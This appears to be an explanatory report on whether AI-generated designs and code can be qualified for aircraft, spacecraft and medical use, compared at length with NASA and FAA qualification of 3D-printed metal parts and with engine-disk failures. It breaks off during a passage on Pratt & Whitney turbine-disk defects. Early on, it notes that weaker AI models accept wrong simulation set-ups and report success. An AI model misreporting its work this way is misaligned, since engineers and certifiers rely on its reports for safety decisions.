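# Qualifying AI-Generated Engineering Designs for Safety-Critical Use

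## What is being qualified when an AI produces a design?

In engineering, qualification is evidence that a material, process, tool or part does what people rely on it to do. It matters most in aircraft, spacecraft, cars and medical devices, where a failure can kill and an authority often has to agree that a product meets the safety rules before anyone may use it. For most of these industries' history, people produced the designs, using software to help them draw and calculate. AI generators now do part of that work. An AI generator is an AI model, with its instructions and software tools, that turns requirements into a design or code.

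Authorities already accept some products that nobody can fully inspect. They accept 3D-printed metal flight parts, for example, largely because the manufacturer has tested the printing process, fixed its settings and monitored it ever since. A similar approach to AI would be to test the generator thoroughly, fix its version and settings, monitor its output, and then trust its designs. Whether this could work depends on what an authority approves and which kinds of mistake the evidence can reveal.

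### What AI generators produce

One kind of output is the shape of a part. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra to improve a magnesium stent, a small metal mesh tube that a balloon expands inside a blood vessel. The model could change about 1,650 values in the stent's computer-aided design (CAD) model and run up to 15 finite-element simulations, which estimate stress and strain by dividing a part into many small pieces. Each simulation took about two hours. Within that limit, the model lowered the strain in the stent's bends by 32%, by the measure the researchers had chosen. Tosca, an industrial shape-optimisation program, improved the same starting design by about 10% and then stopped improving. The researchers also tested an earlier design by the same model in a separate, more detailed simulation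 that the model had never been given, and found 14% less strain than in the original. All of this evidence comes from simulation, and people still wrote the simulation set-up because weaker models accept wrong set-ups and report success.

Some AI systems also produce the engineering analysis of a design. *A Multidisciplinary Design and Optimization (MDO) Agent Driven by Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system in which one AI component writes the CAD model and another writes the simulation code, runs the analysis and extracts the performance figures. A mistake in the second component could make a weak part look strong. *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (2026) separates design from analysis more fully. Once the agent reports that a design is ready, a separate program outside its control runs the analysis and checks the results against pass/fail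 requirements.

AI generators also write source code. The stent agent wrote its own Python programs to study the simulation results, and many CAD generators work by writing a script that draws the part. *Foundation Models for Automatic CAD Generation* (2026) tested seven models on writing such scripts from plain-English descriptions, such as a 150 by 100 by 4 millimetre plate with a circle of six bolt holes. A script can run without errors and still produce a part with wrong dimensions or missing features. Programs like these stay on the engineer's computer, but code that goes into the product needs stronger evidence because no one checks its output before the machine acts on it.

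AI-generated designs have recently come into use in critical applications. Mobility Engineering's *Physical Designs by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by a NASA partner, described the practice as still in its infancy and stressed how much human input it needed.

For example, an AI generator might propose the shape of a metal bracket that holds equipment in an aircraft. It might also write a short function that limits the command sent to a valve so that the valve never opens too far.

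In both cases the AI finishes its work before the product enters service and is not part of the product. The bracket is a fixed shape and the function is a fixed text, so engineers can examine either one for as long as they like. By contrast, an AI model that makes decisions on board, for instance by recognising a runway from a camera image, is part of the product, and an authority has to judge how it will respond to images that nobody has yet seen.

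### Certification, qualification and approval

Park and James warn in the training course *NASA's Approach to Additive Manufacturing Certification* that the meanings of "qualification" and "certification" vary between industries and even within them. In the usage they describe as common, qualification applies to parts and processes, while certification applies to designs, subsystems and whole systems. The responsible authority grants certification once the evidence covers both the design and the hardware as built. A manufacturer can therefore use a qualified process to print a qualified bracket for an aircraft that is not certified.

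Verification and validation are also easy to confuse. Verification checks whether a product meets its requirements, and validation checks whether those were the right requirements for the job. *Product Validation*, a chapter of NASA's systems engineering handbook, bases verification on every "shall" statement in the specification and validation on how the system performs for its users in its intended environment. Suppose the valve function is required never to command more than 80% of full opening. A function that cuts every larger command down to 80% passes verification. But if the pipe downstream can only handle the flow at 60% opening, the function is still dangerous, and comparing the code with its specification won't reveal the danger. NASA acknowledges that systems sometimes pass verification and then fail validation, which leads to a good deal of rework.

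In aviation, the law also separates approval of a design from approval of its production. Ashforth (2024), in *Regulations for AM*, a presentation from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lists three approvals:

- A design approval, such as a type certificate, covers the drawings, specifications and other information that define the product.
- A production approval allows a company to make the product according to that design and under an approved quality system.
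- An airworthiness approval certifies that an individual aircraft, engine, propeller or article conforms to the approved design and is in a condition for safe operation.

The second approval makes the third much easier to obtain. The FAA's *Production Certificates* explains that the holder of a production certificate makes duplicates of an approved design and can obtain an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft "without further showing". The authority examines the design closely once, and after that each copy mainly has to match it.

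The two sides overlap. When a fabrication method needs close control to produce consistently sound parts, US rules require the manufacturer to follow an approved process specification, and Ashforth points out that this specification is part of the approved design. For a printed bracket, the FAA therefore approves both the shape and the instructions for printing it. The AI generator that proposed the shape is not part of either, because it ran before there was a design to approve.

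### Why manufacturers qualify processes

Testing every part without checking the process that made it is often not enough to ensure safety. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices as well as drugs, explained why in its *Guideline on General Principles of Process Validation* (1987), which it has since replaced. According to the guideline, some tests of finished products are not sensitive enough, and others do not reveal every variation that could affect safety. In some cases only a destructive test would show that the manufacturing had gone well. For example, an engineer can find out exactly how much load a bracket carries by pulling it until it breaks, but that bracket can't then be used on an aircraft.

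The need for statistical evidence makes the problem worse. Engineers calculate a part's strength from design values, which are statistically based material properties. NASA's *Additive Manufacturing Requirements for Spaceflight Systems* (2021) defines one such statistical bound as a value that at least 99% of the material will equal or exceed, with 95% confidence. Without any assumption about how strength varies, an engineer has to break 299 specimens before the weakest result can serve as that bound, since 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. Assumptions about the shape of the distribution reduce that number, but a space programme that needs only four brackets still cannot get this evidence by testing the brackets themselves.

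Process qualification takes its evidence from the production process. The manufacturer tests many specimens, fixes the settings and conditions that could change the result, and then monitors production for changes. NASA (2026) requires this for each individual printing machine and compares it with how aerospace companies already qualify welding.

The FDA called the same idea "process validation", which is confusing because "validation" has another meaning. The FDA defined the term as documented evidence giving "a high degree of assurance" that a process will consistently make products that meet their specifications. This definition takes the specification as given, so a validated process can still consistently make a badly designed bracket. The FDA also expected testing of finished products to play a major role in almost all cases, and did not regard process evidence as a substitute for testing.

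### Random defects and systematic faults

Copies of the same part differ slightly. One printed bracket may contain a pore that the next one lacks, and a manufacturer can estimate how often such random defects occur by testing more specimens. A systematic fault is a mistake in a requirement, a design or a program, and every copy has it. If the AI generator drew an inside corner too sharp, every bracket has that sharp corner, however well the printer runs. Some faults fall between these categories, such as a wrong furnace setting that spoils a whole batch. Engineers can learn a lot about random defects by repeating the same test on a thousand copies, but they learn almost nothing new about the design. If they find a systematic fault in one copy, however, they know that every other copy has it too.

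Safety standards treat random and systematic failures differently. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Failures and Failure Classification* explains that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, divides failures by cause into random hardware faults and systematic faults, which include software faults. Random hardware faults include failures of components that wear out in service and of components that were poor from the start. *Random versus Systematic Failures*, by the safety consultancy exida, recounts that the committees behind such standards decided to include random failures in the probability calculations and leave out systematic ones. They reasoned that a change could fix a systematic failure permanently, which is true once someone has found the failure.

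The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996, failed because of a systematic fault that nobody had found in time. The rocket carried two units for measuring its position and movement, one active and one on standby, with identical hardware and software. About 37 seconds into the flight sequence, both stopped almost simultaneously, and the rocket veered off course and broke up. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the shutdowns to an error in converting a single number from one format to another. The developers had identified seven variables that could cause such an error but protected only four, partly to limit the computer's workload and partly because they believed the other three could not grow too large. They were wrong about one of those three. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error, on the assumption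 that its hardware had failed and the backup would take over. But the backup ran the same software, so it shut down too, even though the hardware in both units still worked.

Part of the mistake was in the requirements. The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, and the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification, which the supplier followed. The Board found that a ground test with simulated flight data for the new rocket would have exposed the problem, but nobody ran one. It advised assuming that software is faulty until the best accepted methods show that it is correct. People wrote the Ariane code, but the advice applies equally to a valve function generated by AI.

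### The one-in-a-billion target

The often-cited aviation safety target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours comes from the rules for systems and equipment on transport aeroplanes, the category that includes airliners. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes a catastrophic failure condition as one that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aeroplane. Each such condition must be "extremely improbable", which the FAA translates into a probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour, averaged over the whole life of every aeroplane of the type. For a fleet of 1,000 aeroplanes that each fly 60,000 hours, a condition exactly at the limit has an expected 0.06 occurrences, so it would never occur in most such fleets.

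British regulators derived the number while they were working on Concorde and the requirements that followed it. They took a rate of about one severe accident per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of these accidents came from the aircraft's systems. That left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system-related catastrophes together. Analysing every hazard jointly was impractical, so they assumed no more than 100 catastrophic conditions and gave each an equal share:

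10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

To demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion per flight hour with 95% confidence, a test programme would need about three billion hours without a failure. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of components. If two independent channels each fail about once in 30,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is roughly one in a billion. The calculation is invalid if the channels are not independent, as when both run the same faulty program.

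The FAA limits the use of the number in several ways. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. The figures apply only to "statistically controllable" hazards, and the FAA does not treat them as goals for the accident rate. Most importantly for AI-generated designs, the FAA classes a mistake in requirements, design or implementation as an error, which may cause a failure but does not count as one. Where a system is too complex to test exhaustively, applicants can address errors through development assurance, which is planned work to find and correct mistakes, done more rigorously where the consequences would be worse.

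So the valve function has no failure rate that an engineer could enter into the calculation. The rules that apply to the bracket depend on where it sits. The main structure of an aeroplane falls under separate rules for strength and fatigue, to which the billion-hour figure does not apply. If the bracket is a structural element within a system, such as the flight controls, the ban on catastrophic single failures does apply, and meeting the rules on fatigue and damage is generally not enough to show that the bracket will not fail. The billion-hour target concerns hours of flight with a design that engineers have already examined for errors, so it should not be read as requiring an AI generator to make fewer than one mistake in a billion designs.

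Process qualification has a similar starting point. Evidence about a printer supports a prediction about the next copy of a bracket whose shape somebody has already checked. An AI generator's next output is usually a new shape or a new program, and any mistake in it will appear in every copy. Even if the generator has produced a thousand good designs, it is unclear how much that record proves about the next one.

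## How are 3D-printed flight parts qualified without testing every part to destruction?

Manufacturers of 3D-printed flight parts test many sample pieces and a few complete parts to destruction, then fly other parts made by the same process. NASA-STD-6030, NASA's 2021 standard for printed spaceflight hardware, sets out how to do this. The manufacturer first shows that a particular machine turns a particular powder into sound metal. It then shows that the same machine can make a particular part, freezes the process, and checks every later build for signs that something has changed. The FAA's 2023 advisory circular AC 33.15-3, *Powder Bed Fusion Additive Manufacturing Process for Aircraft Engine Parts*, describes a similar approach for engines.

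NASA's standard sets requirements for all printed hardware in crewed spacecraft and includes guidance on relaxing them for other missions. The FAA circular is less binding. It describes one acceptable way to meet the agency's rule on engine materials, but an engine maker may propose another. Parts with a limited service life may need further evidence.

Both cover powder bed fusion, in which a machine spreads a thin layer of metal powder, melts the part's cross-section with a laser or an electron beam, and repeats this for each layer. An engineer who machines a bracket from a metal plate can test the plate first. Printing forms the metal and the part at the same time, so the metal's strength depends on how the build goes. The FAA warns that printing can leave pores, unmelted particles and flat gaps where layers did not fuse. The gaps may be only one or two layers thick, which makes them hard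 to detect. An inspector might therefore miss a flaw that a better-controlled process would have prevented.

### Sorting parts by the consequences of failure

Engineers first decide how much evidence a part needs. NASA puts a part in Class A if its failure could kill or severely injure someone, destroy major hardware or make the mission fail. A part belongs in Class C only if it meets ten conditions, including that its failure would create no hazard and cause the crew no more than minor inconvenience. All other parts go in Class B. NASA bars plastics from Class A, and bars fasteners and printed threads from both A and B, because it considered printing too immature for these uses.

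Classes A and B each have four subclasses, based on how heavily the part is loaded and how hard it is to print and inspect. Engineers use points to score the difficulty of printing and inspection. A part gets five points if neither inspection nor a proof test can cover all of it, three if rough printed surfaces remain where fatigue cracks could start, and two if its walls are less than about eight laser tracks thick. Two similar questions cover the temporary supports that hold the part up during printing. A part with five or more points is high-risk, so a part that engineers can't fully check is always high-risk. Subclass A1 is for heavily loaded, high-risk parts whose failure would have severe consequences.

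Suppose the bracket holds an oxygen tank in a crewed spacecraft and carries heavy loads. If it is solid, with machined surfaces, and inspectors can examine all of it, it would probably be A2. If a designer hollows it out to save weight and leaves internal ribs that no inspection or proof test can cover, it becomes A1. The manufacturer then has to cut up finished brackets throughout production.

### Controlling the powder, the machine and the operators

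The powder has its own specification, which sets requirements for its production method, chemistry, particle size and shape, cleanliness and packaging. The supplier may not correct a finished lot by adding other material.

The manufacturer can reuse powder that the laser did not melt, but the powder can pick up oxygen and change shape with repeated use. For Class A and B parts, the manufacturer therefore sets a limit on reuse and tests metal made from powder at that limit. Powder past the limit may be used for experiments but not for parts. If reused powder no longer meets the specification, the manufacturer may not mix in fresh powder to correct it.

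NASA's *Additive Manufacturing Requirements for Equipment and Facility Control* (NASA-STD-6033, 2021) requires each facility to have a plan for calibration, maintenance, contamination control, powder handling and computer security, and to have trained and certified operators. NASA says automated printing still needs skilled operators because it is complex and meticulous work. The agency revalidated the standard without changes in January 2026.

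### Qualifying the material process

The next step is to qualify what NASA calls a material process, which consists of a powder specification, a set of machine settings and the heat treatments that follow printing. The qualification applies to a single machine, identified by its serial number, and the process definition includes that machine's firmware and software versions.

A powder bed machine can have more than 100 process parameters, according to the FAA, including laser power, scan speed, layer thickness, fill pattern and the gas in the chamber. Studies suggest that far fewer may matter. To find out which ones do, the manufacturer varies the parameters in experiments and measures the effect on the metal. It then designates the influential ones as key process variables, sets a tolerance for each, and freezes them. Any later change to a key process variable requires additional qualification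 on every machine where the manufacturer introduces the change.

A frozen variable can still have a permitted range. The FAA wants test specimens to cover that range, including possible variation in gas purity and energy source performance. NASA similarly asks manufacturers to look for defects at the credible extremes of the process. Specimens made in the middle of the range would provide little evidence about parts made at its limits.

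The settings can also remain secret. Some machine makers supply them in a file that the user cannot edit, and NASA accepts this if the qualification record includes the file's name and cryptographic hash. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the contents produces a different code. The manufacturer can therefore show that the file used in production is the one used in the tests, without knowing the settings in it.

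To qualify a process for Class A parts, the manufacturer prints a standard set of test pieces across the build area. Engineers cut some of them open and examine at least 6 square centimetres of cross-section at 50 times magnification. Scattered pores may be acceptable if they make up less than 0.25% of the volume, but unmelted powder or tiny cracks can be grounds for rejection even if they do not measurably weaken the metal, because they suggest a badly tuned or poorly controlled process. Most safety-relevant metal parts also need hot isostatic pressing, which applies heat and high pressure together to reduce the risk from voids.

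The minimum set of mechanical tests for a Class A process consists of 39 specimens:

- 15 tensile tests, which pull a specimen until it breaks.
- 15 fatigue tests, of which 10 use many small load cycles and 5 use fewer, larger ones.
- 3 fracture toughness tests, which measure how well the metal resists the growth of a crack.
- 6 tensile tests at high and low temperatures.

If the manufacturer wants permission to restart an interrupted build, it may need ten more specimens that include a restart. The minimum of 39 specimens applies to each laser, because each can go wrong independently, so a machine with four lasers needs at least 156. A second machine with an equivalent configuration can qualify with 17 specimens per laser if it uses the same powder controls and heat treatments. The FAA advises validating each machine separately, even when the machines run identical settings.

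### From broken specimens to a design value

These tests show that the machine can make sound metal, but an engineer designing the bracket also needs a strength figure that will hold for future builds. NASA therefore requires a database of material properties. The database is mature enough for Class A parts when its main strength and fatigue data cover at least five powder lots and ten builds, with as many heat-treatment lots, and no single lot dominates. This variety matters because powder that meets its specification can still differ from lot to lot. A Class B part may rely on fewer lots if its own powder lot is in the data and NASA approves the exception for that part.

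The manufacturer needs at least 100 tensile specimens to set the first strength values. If the results follow a normal distribution, the engineer calculates a lower bound as

design value = x̄ − k × s,

where x̄ is the average strength of the specimens, s is their standard deviation, and k is a factor that depends on the number of specimens. If the engineer knew the true average and standard deviation, a k of 2.33 would put 99% of the material above the bound. Test results only provide estimates, so k has to be larger. It is about 2.68 for 100 specimens and 3.98 for ten. The 95% confidence means that if many engineers repeated the whole test programme, about 95% of them would arrive at a bound that at least 99% of the material really does exceed.

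Suppose 100 specimens have an average strength of 1,000 megapascals (MPa, a unit of stress) and a standard deviation of 20 MPa. The formula gives

1,000 − 2.68 × 20 ≈ 946 MPa.

NASA would not normally accept that figure. A well-controlled printer can make standard specimens that are very similar to one another, while real parts vary more because their shapes heat and cool differently. For a sample of 100 to 299 metal specimens, NASA therefore requires engineers to assume a standard deviation of at least 3.5% of the average, unless the data already include the differences between specimens and parts. In the example this is 35 MPa, and the bound falls to

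1,000 − 2.68 × 35 ≈ 906 MPa.

The assumption about the distribution lets an engineer use 100 specimens instead of the 299 needed without it. However, the bound lies in the far lower tail, where 100 specimens provide about one observation, so the result depends heavily on choosing the right distribution. NASA requires a distribution that properly fits the data, but it does not have to be normal.

Both calculations also assume that the specimens and the future part come from the same stable population. If the laser loses power after the tests, the 100 specimens no longer represent the parts being made, and no choice of k will correct for that. The FAA warns that values derived before the powder and the process are stable may not satisfy its materials rule.

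The 906 MPa figure applies to solid metal with fully machined surfaces. Many printed parts have thin walls, holes, internal passages or surfaces that no tool can reach, and these features can make the metal weaker. The FAA asks applicants to print specimens with the same features, measure the difference in strength and subtract it from the baseline. It calls this a "debit". If thin-walled specimens were 5% weaker, the value for the bracket's thin walls would drop from 906 to about 861 MPa. Heat from a later manufacturing step, such as brazing, or from the engine itself can require another debit.

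Rough surfaces mainly reduce fatigue life. NASA doubts that a single multiplier can usually capture such effects, because they also tend to increase the scatter in test results, so it expects separate fatigue tests. It calls the figure for the bulk metal a "material allowable" and the figure after these adjustments a "design value". Printed metal can also be weaker across its layers than along them. The engineer then either uses the value for the weakest direction or calculates with a separate value for each direction.

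### Approving and freezing the process for one part

The evidence so far supports any part that the machine might make from that metal, but the remaining steps concern one design. The organisation responsible for a Class A or B part writes a production plan and submits it to NASA for approval. The plan covers the build layout, the main production steps and the witness specimens. It also contains the argument that the part will be strong enough, based on the strength and fracture analyses, the inspections and any proof test. The plan identifies the regions that no inspection can verify after the build, where process control is the only protection.

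The manufacturer then makes a preproduction article, a complete part printed in the final build layout and put through every later treatment. Engineers measure it, cut it up, and test metal from inside it, especially from the areas most likely to cause trouble. These tests check whether separate specimens represent the part, since a standard test bar beside the bracket may cool differently from a thick corner of the bracket.

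Specialists in design, structures, materials, production and safety then hold a readiness review, which a NASA representative must attend for classes A1 and A2. If the responsible organisation approves the outcome, the process for making that part is frozen. After that, nobody may add, remove or move anything in the build, including supports and test specimens, without the organisation's written approval. The manufacturer may not even print a different serial number into each bracket, because every build would then differ slightly from the qualified one.

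Parts in classes A1 to B2 also need a qualification test, which is done on parts made with the frozen process. The test shows that the part performs as the mission requires and lasts long enough. By default, NASA does not allow manufacturers to replace this test with analysis, because printed designs may fail in ways that nobody anticipated. An organisation that cannot test a part directly can propose another argument in the production plan.

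### Accepting each build

The frozen process can still produce a bad build, so the manufacturer prints witness specimens alongside the parts. The specimens usually stand upright, because a poor build tends to affect vertical strength the most. The manufacturer gives them the same heat treatments as the parts and then tests them. The table shows NASA's minimum numbers for a laser powder bed build that has to be judged on its own results.

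| Specimen | A1 | B1 | B4 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensile | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Fatigue | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Microstructure | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Chemistry | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full-height spare | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Complete part | 1 per 6 flight parts | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The requirement for a complete part in the last row applies to A1 parts that engineers cannot fully inspect. A programme that flies twelve of the hollow brackets must evaluate two more the same way as the preproduction article, normally by cutting them up.

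Parts printed on a machine with a good recent record need fewer test specimens. For Class A and B parts, the minimum falls from six tensile specimens to four, and fatigue specimens are no longer necessary. To use this reduced testing, the manufacturer must have at least 30 results from ten or more recent builds and must print a larger set of test pieces every 60 days.

The acceptance limits come from past results rather than from the design value. Suppose earlier witness specimens averaged 1,000 MPa with a standard deviation of 20 MPa, and the manufacturer compares the average of four specimens from each new build with that history. If the specimens vary independently, the standard deviation of the four-specimen average is 20/√4 = 10 MPa. Conventional control limits lie three of these standard deviations either side of the historical mean, at 970 and 1,030 MPa.

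Four specimens from a new build measure 955, 958, 962 and 965 MPa, an average of 960. Each is well above the 906 MPa bound, but the build fails the check because its average is too low. The low average suggests the machine is no longer producing the metal described in the database, and nobody yet knows what else has changed. The manufacturer must investigate the part and the machine's history. If the machine may be at fault, it loses its qualified status until engineers find and correct the cause. NASA leaves the exact statistical model to the manufacturer, and real limits also have to allow for normal differences between builds.

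Small samples are bad at detecting small changes. If the true average in this example fell by 20 MPa, each build would have about a 16% chance of failing the check, so the manufacturer would make about six builds on average before noticing. With six specimens, the chance would be about 29%. This is one reason to require more specimens when a build has no recent history to support it.

Even a large number of witness specimens can miss a local fault. If the laser briefly fails to melt a patch inside the bracket, the specimens beside it may be perfect. NASA acknowledges that specimens may not reveal local or intermittent problems, and that no known set of process controls rules out every kind of printing failure. It therefore requires inspection of the whole surface and volume of each Class A part, using a method that has been shown to find flaws of the relevant size. The production plan must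 state any gaps in that coverage. Class B parts also need full inspection, but the manufacturer does not have to prove what size of flaw the method can find. NASA does not require this inspection for Class C parts.

Class A and B parts normally undergo a proof test as well. If no other guidance applies, NASA suggests testing at 1.2 times the highest load expected in service. The FAA also combines inspection with other evidence, and asks engine makers to cut up sample parts periodically so that the samples eventually cover every position in the build chamber.

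Qualification combines evidence about the printing process with evidence about each design and the finished parts. Engineers analyse the stresses in each new design and test how the finished part performs, and inspectors examine every part whose failure would be most serious. Process qualification provides the strength figures for the analysis. It is also the main evidence for properties that only a destructive test could measure and for places that no inspection can reach.

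### Why NASA excludes printers that adjust themselves

Some printers monitor the build and change their own settings in response, for example by reducing power when they detect overheating. NASA excludes such closed-loop control by default, even though it could prevent damage. It also excludes software that changes the settings in advance based on a prediction of how the build will behave.

The rule requires fixed settings because they limit how much the manufacturer has to test. A modest number of builds, in the middle and at the edges of the permitted ranges, can represent all later builds. If the printer chooses its own settings, the manufacturer also has to qualify the algorithm that chooses them, because it may respond to a new shape with an untested combination. The rule still allows a complicated process, such as one with different settings for a part's outline, interior and overhanging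 surfaces, as long as the manufacturer fixes all of them beforehand.

A programme can ask NASA to approve an exception to this exclusion, and most of the standard could still apply. But the manufacturer would have to establish the quality and strength of the metal separately for each part, which NASA calls a "point design" approach. The exclusion affects many electron-beam printers, and some machines that melt powder or wire as they deposit it, because they use feedback.

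Sensors that only observe are welcome, and a manufacturer can use their data to decide, for instance, where to inspect more closely. To use the data as evidence for accepting a part, the manufacturer has to qualify the sensor system as it would any other inspection method. It must understand the physics behind the signal, show that a particular defect causes that signal, and measure how reliably the system detects the defect. Even then, NASA does not accept monitoring as a complete replacement for inspection.

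### What a new part has to repeat

Most of this work takes place before the first flight part exists. For a new material on a new type of machine, NASA expects developing the process to take many times more work than formally qualifying it. Some of the tests are also slow. NASA defines a fatigue limit at ten million load cycles or more, and a test machine that applies 50 cycles per second needs more than two days to put one specimen through ten million. A part that will experience a hundred million cycles may need tests that long, which take about 23 days each. The manufacturer also has to obtain five powder lots, complete ten builds and wait for heat treatments and laboratory results.

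Manufacturers therefore have good reason to spread the cost over many parts. The qualified material process and the database do not depend on a part's shape, so every part made from that metal on that machine can use them. Witness results from one part also add to the continuous control record that supports the next, even when the parts differ.

Qualifying a part family would reduce the work further. A family is a group of parts similar enough in shape, size and loading to also share some of the part-specific evidence. NASA's default approach is to qualify each Class A or B part individually, with its own production plan, preproduction article and readiness review. The closest equivalent to a family is in Class C, where a project may cover a few similar parts in one simplified plan. For the higher classes, a manufacturer can agree on partial requalification after minor changes, but NASA expects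 a change to the part's geometry to require a new preproduction article. If an engineer thickens one rib of the bracket, the evidence about the powder, the machine and the metal still applies, but the manufacturer has to resubmit the production plan to NASA for approval, print another bracket and cut it up.

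## Where has process qualification failed for physical parts?

Process qualification depends on a prediction that the metal a manufacturer makes later will behave like the metal that engineers tested. Accident investigations and safety directives point to four reasons why such a prediction can go wrong:

- A dangerous defect is too rare or too local for the tests to catch.
- The feedstock changes after the tests.
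- Someone falsifies the test records.
- Someone uses a part in conditions that the tests did not cover.

### Defects too rare for sampling to catch

On 19 July 1989, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart in cruising flight. The fragments disabled all three hydraulic systems that powered the flight controls, and the aeroplane crashed as the crew tried to land at Sioux City, Iowa. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *United Airlines Flight 232 McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10*, records 111 deaths among the 296 people on board.

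The failure began with a flaw in the engine's titanium fan disk, the wheel that holds the fan blades. The engine maker, General Electric (GE), required its suppliers to melt the titanium twice in a vacuum. During melting, one spot absorbed too much nitrogen and became hard alpha, a brittle form of titanium. This spot left a cavity about 1.4 millimetres long on the surface of the disk's central hole. A fatigue crack started there early in the disk's life and grew over 15,503 flights until the disk burst.

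The disk was still within its approved life of 18,000 flights. GE had calculated that no crack would start for at least 54,000 flights, and the FAA had divided that figure by three for safety. But the calculation assumed metal without defects, so the safety factor did not protect a disk with a defect.

The titanium supplier and GE carried out four inspections before the disk entered service. Two used ultrasound, which can find cracks and voids but can miss hard alpha that has neither. GE also etched the surface with acid to reveal abnormal metal, but did so before the final machining. Investigators concluded that the flaw would have been apparent if GE had etched the finished shape.

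The airline then inspected the disk six times with a fluorescent dye that seeps into cracks. At the last inspection, 760 flights before the accident, the crack was about 12 millimetres long and the dye had entered it, yet the inspector accepted the disk. The inspector may have missed the crack because the disk hung from a cable through its central hole, which hid part of the surface.

GE switched to triple-melted titanium soon after the supplier melted the metal for this disk. The change made defects rarer but did not eliminate them. In 1983, a triple-melted disk in another type of engine burst after only 256 flights.

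Testing a few more disks would probably not have helped. Suppose that one disk in 1,000 contains a dangerous defect, and engineers cut up ten disks and examine them perfectly. The chance that they find at least one defect is

1 − 0.999^10 ≈ 1%.

If about one disk in 1,000 were dangerous, cutting up about 3,000 disks would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. A fleet with 3,000 disks would contain about three dangerous ones.

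Engineers now deal with this problem through damage tolerance, which assumes that some disks contain defects. They estimate how often a defect of each size will occur in a highly stressed part of the disk, and how many flights the resulting crack would take to break the disk. They must then show that the probability of a fracture is acceptably low. After the accident, the FAA sponsored a review team on titanium rotating parts, and the NTSB returned to the team's results when it investigated a later fan hub fracture. The FAA has since issued guidance on damage tolerance for engine rotors, and separate guidance on the holes in them.

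### Faults that witness specimens miss

Printed parts can have a similar problem within a single build. NASA warns that witness specimens can miss local faults, and one of its own projects shows why. *Additive Manufacturing in Space*, by Ely, Gradl and Park, describes two rocket combustion chambers from the same build. One completed 51 engine starts, meeting the project's goal. The other came apart on its ninth start, at a line where the printer had stopped and restarted.

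Investigators found that a high concentration of pores had weakened the metal around that line. Degraded laser optics and other lapses in process control may have contributed. The chambers were development parts, so the process was not fully qualified, but qualification has to prevent this kind of fault.

An upright test bar can easily miss a fault like this because it normally breaks in its narrow middle section. If a build is 300 millimetres tall and that section is 25 millimetres long, the bar tests about 8% of the build's height, and a fault lasting only a few layers will probably lie above or below the tested section. Engineers can place bars at several heights, or use one that runs the full height of the build, but each bar still samples only one position on the build plate. In NASA's case, even a complete chamber from the same build was a poor guide to the other.

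The failure helps explain why NASA may require extra specimens before it allows restarts. Those specimens show the effect of a restart only when the printer is working as it did during the tests, not what happens if the optics later degrade. Ely and colleagues therefore recommend that manufacturers study early in development how small process changes affect the metal, and work out in advance how the process could fail. They also question whether a single calibration is enough to show that a machine has not drifted.

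### A change in the powder

Some jet engine disks are made from nickel powder, though not by 3D printing. Manufacturers press the hot powder into solid metal, often forge it, and then machine it to shape. Powder lets them use strong alloys whose ingredients would separate unevenly in a conventional casting. But the powder always contains a few foreign particles. The FAA advisory circular *Fatigue Life of Nickel Powder Rotating Life-Limited Parts* (AC 33.70-4, 2023) explains that molten metal wears small pieces of ceramic off the crucible and the nozzle. Sieves remove most of the larger pieces, but a long, thin one can pass through lengthwise.

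Each of these inclusions could start a crack if it is large enough and in a highly stressed place. The FAA warns that the limited amount of metal in a test programme is unlikely to contain the largest inclusion that production will eventually create. Engineers therefore have to extrapolate. In one method, they pull large bars until they break and measure the inclusion at each fracture, on the assumption that it was the largest in the bar. If the sizes follow a Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use for the largest values in samples, then

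most likely largest inclusion in n bars = μ + β × ln(n),

where μ is the most likely largest size in one bar and β measures how much the largest size varies between bars. Suppose μ is 50 micrometres and β is 10. For as much metal as 10,000 bars contain, the formula gives

50 + 10 × ln(10,000) ≈ 142 micrometres.

The amount of metal is 10,000 times larger, but the largest inclusion is less than three times the size. Engineers can design for that as long as all the inclusions come from the same stable process. The FAA also describes unusually large "rogue" inclusions, which often do not fit the pattern of the smaller ones. It acknowledges that the maximum size engineers should assume is unclear.

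It therefore recommends measuring inclusions in more than one way. Engineers can, for instance, float them out of the powder in a dense liquid or dissolve the metal around them in acid. They can also add artificial inclusions of a known size to the powder and test how quickly these cause cracks. The FAA wants the measurements to continue throughout the product's life, because a size distribution from ten years ago may not describe today's powder.

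Pratt & Whitney's experience shows what can happen when some of the powder is worse than the rest. On 18 March 2020, a turbine disk failed in a V2500 engine on a Vietnam Airlines A321, sending debris into the engine cowling and forcing the crew to abort a takeoff. Aviation Week's *Material Defect Prompts PW1100G-JM Inspection Mandate* reports that Pratt & Whitney found the wider problem while investigating this failure. The company blamed an undetected defect below the disk's surface, according to American Machinist, and identified 55 engines of a newer type, the PW1100G geared turbofan, that needed replacement disks. The PW1100G powers many of Airbus's A320neo aircraft. The FAA (2022) then issued a directive for two other Pratt & Whitney models, the PW1500G and PW1900G.

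In October 2022, the FAA ordered ultrasonic inspections of more PW1100G turbine disks. Then a PW1100G's compressor rotor broke apart during another takeoff, which the crew also aborted. By August 2023, Pratt & Whitney had identified 201 engines with suspect turbine disks, according to Airlinerwatch's *EU and US Extend Deadlines for Inspection of Pratt and Whitney PW1100G* (2023).

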